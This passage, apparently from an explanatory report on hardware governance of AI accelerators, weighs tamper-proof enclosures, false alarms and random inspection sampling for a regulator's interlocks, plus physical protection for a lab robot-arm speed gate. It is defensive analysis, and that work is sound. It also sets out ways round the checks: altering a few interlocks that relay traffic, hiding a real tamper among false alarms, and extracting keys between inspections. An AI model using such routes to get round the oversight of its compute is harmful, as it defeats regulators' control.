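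False alarms limit how severe the response can be. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* describes the dilemma of making a mesh sensitive to attacks but tolerant of normal changes in its surroundings. If each enclosure in Case A had a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, 10,000 enclosures would produce about 100 a year, or about two a week. The company would have good reason to object if every alarm destroyed an accelerator. The false alarms would also give it a ready excuse for a real one, since staff would be used to them.

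A reversible lock seems better than permanent destruction for Case A. The accelerator would stop after an alarm, and the regulator would inspect it before restoring its keys. Destruction is easier to justify against a state that might seize the whole data centre, but the threat statement for Case A excludes that adversary.

### How good the best enclosures are

Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states can probably do it. They could not estimate the cost of defeating each additional device. That cost matters a great deal in Case A, because a method that takes a state laboratory a month per interlock would be nearly useless against 2,000 of them.

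As of an April 2025 count, four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest FIPS 140 rating, level 4. That number may have changed, and some of the certificates may be on NIST's historical list, so a buyer should check before relying on any of the four. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The manufacturers publish little about how the protections work, so the lack of published attacks is only modest evidence of strength.

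These devices protect cryptographic processors, so designers would have to adapt the enclosures to an accelerator's shape and heat. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop an enclosure along with the other parts of flexHEG. The programme would aim to produce a prototype that works in a realistic setting, which the industry would then develop further. One of flexHEG's designers wrote the essay, so the budget is the designers' own estimate. A regulator who needs protection for accelerators next year will probably have to rely on seals, cameras and inspections.

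### Inspecting the interlocks in Case A

Inspections help the regulator because the company may have to alter many interlocks, while the regulator needs to find only one. Suppose the company has altered 100 of the 10,000, and inspectors choose 300 at random. Each altered interlock has a 3% chance of being chosen, so the chance that none is chosen is about 0.97^100, or 5%. If inspectors always recognise an altered interlock, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

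If each inspection catches only half of the altered interlocks it examines, the 3% falls to 1.5%. The chance of finding at least one is then 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%.

| Interlocks altered | Inspectors catch every one they examine | Inspectors catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the company needs to alter 2,000 interlocks, 300 inspections have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, even if inspectors recognise only 5% of the altered interlocks they examine. If it needs to alter only ten, because a few accelerators can relay traffic for the rest, 300 inspections will probably miss them all. Even with perfect inspectors, the regulator would have to inspect about 2,600 interlocks to have a 95% chance of finding one of the ten. Preventing the relaying would probably be cheaper than doing that many inspections.

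Repeating the inspections also helps. If the ten interlocks stayed altered for six months, and inspectors who caught every altered interlock they examined checked a new random sample of 300 each month, the chance of finding at least one would rise to about 84%. At half an hour per interlock, each round would take five inspectors about four working days.

The figures for imperfect inspectors assume that each inspection succeeds or fails independently. But if the company has found a method the inspectors cannot detect at all, examining more interlocks won't help. If there is a 50% chance of this, the chance of finding an altered interlock when 100 have been altered would be about 48%, not 78%. The regulator should therefore use several kinds of check, such as examining the seals, weighing the device and comparing X-ray images with those of a trusted sample.

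The inspectors also have to choose the sample themselves and reach the interlocks before anyone can replace them. A surprise visit works well against an alteration that must stay in place throughout a two-month training run, but less well against an employee who needs only a few minutes to extract a signing key and then removes the equipment. The interlock itself would look normal afterwards, so the broken seal might be the only evidence.

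### Why sampling does not help in Case B

The laboratory in Case B has only one gate, so it cannot rely on inspecting a sample. It can inspect that gate every morning, but a visitor could alter it at noon and would need the arm to move only once before the next inspection.

The laboratory therefore needs protection that works immediately. A locked metal cabinet around the gate, the drive and the wiring between them would probably keep out a visitor with hand tools for ten minutes. A switch on the door could stop the arm whenever someone opened the cabinet. If the arm might be holding something dangerous, the switch should trigger a controlled stop that keeps the grip closed, rather than cut all power.

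The technician who wants faster experiments is harder to guard against, because the job sometimes requires opening the cabinet. The safety officer, who keeps the key, should be present when the technician works inside. Before the arm runs again, they should make sure nobody is near it and send it a command just above the speed limit to confirm that the gate blocks it. This test takes a minute and would reveal a wire that bypasses the gate, even if the seal is unbroken.
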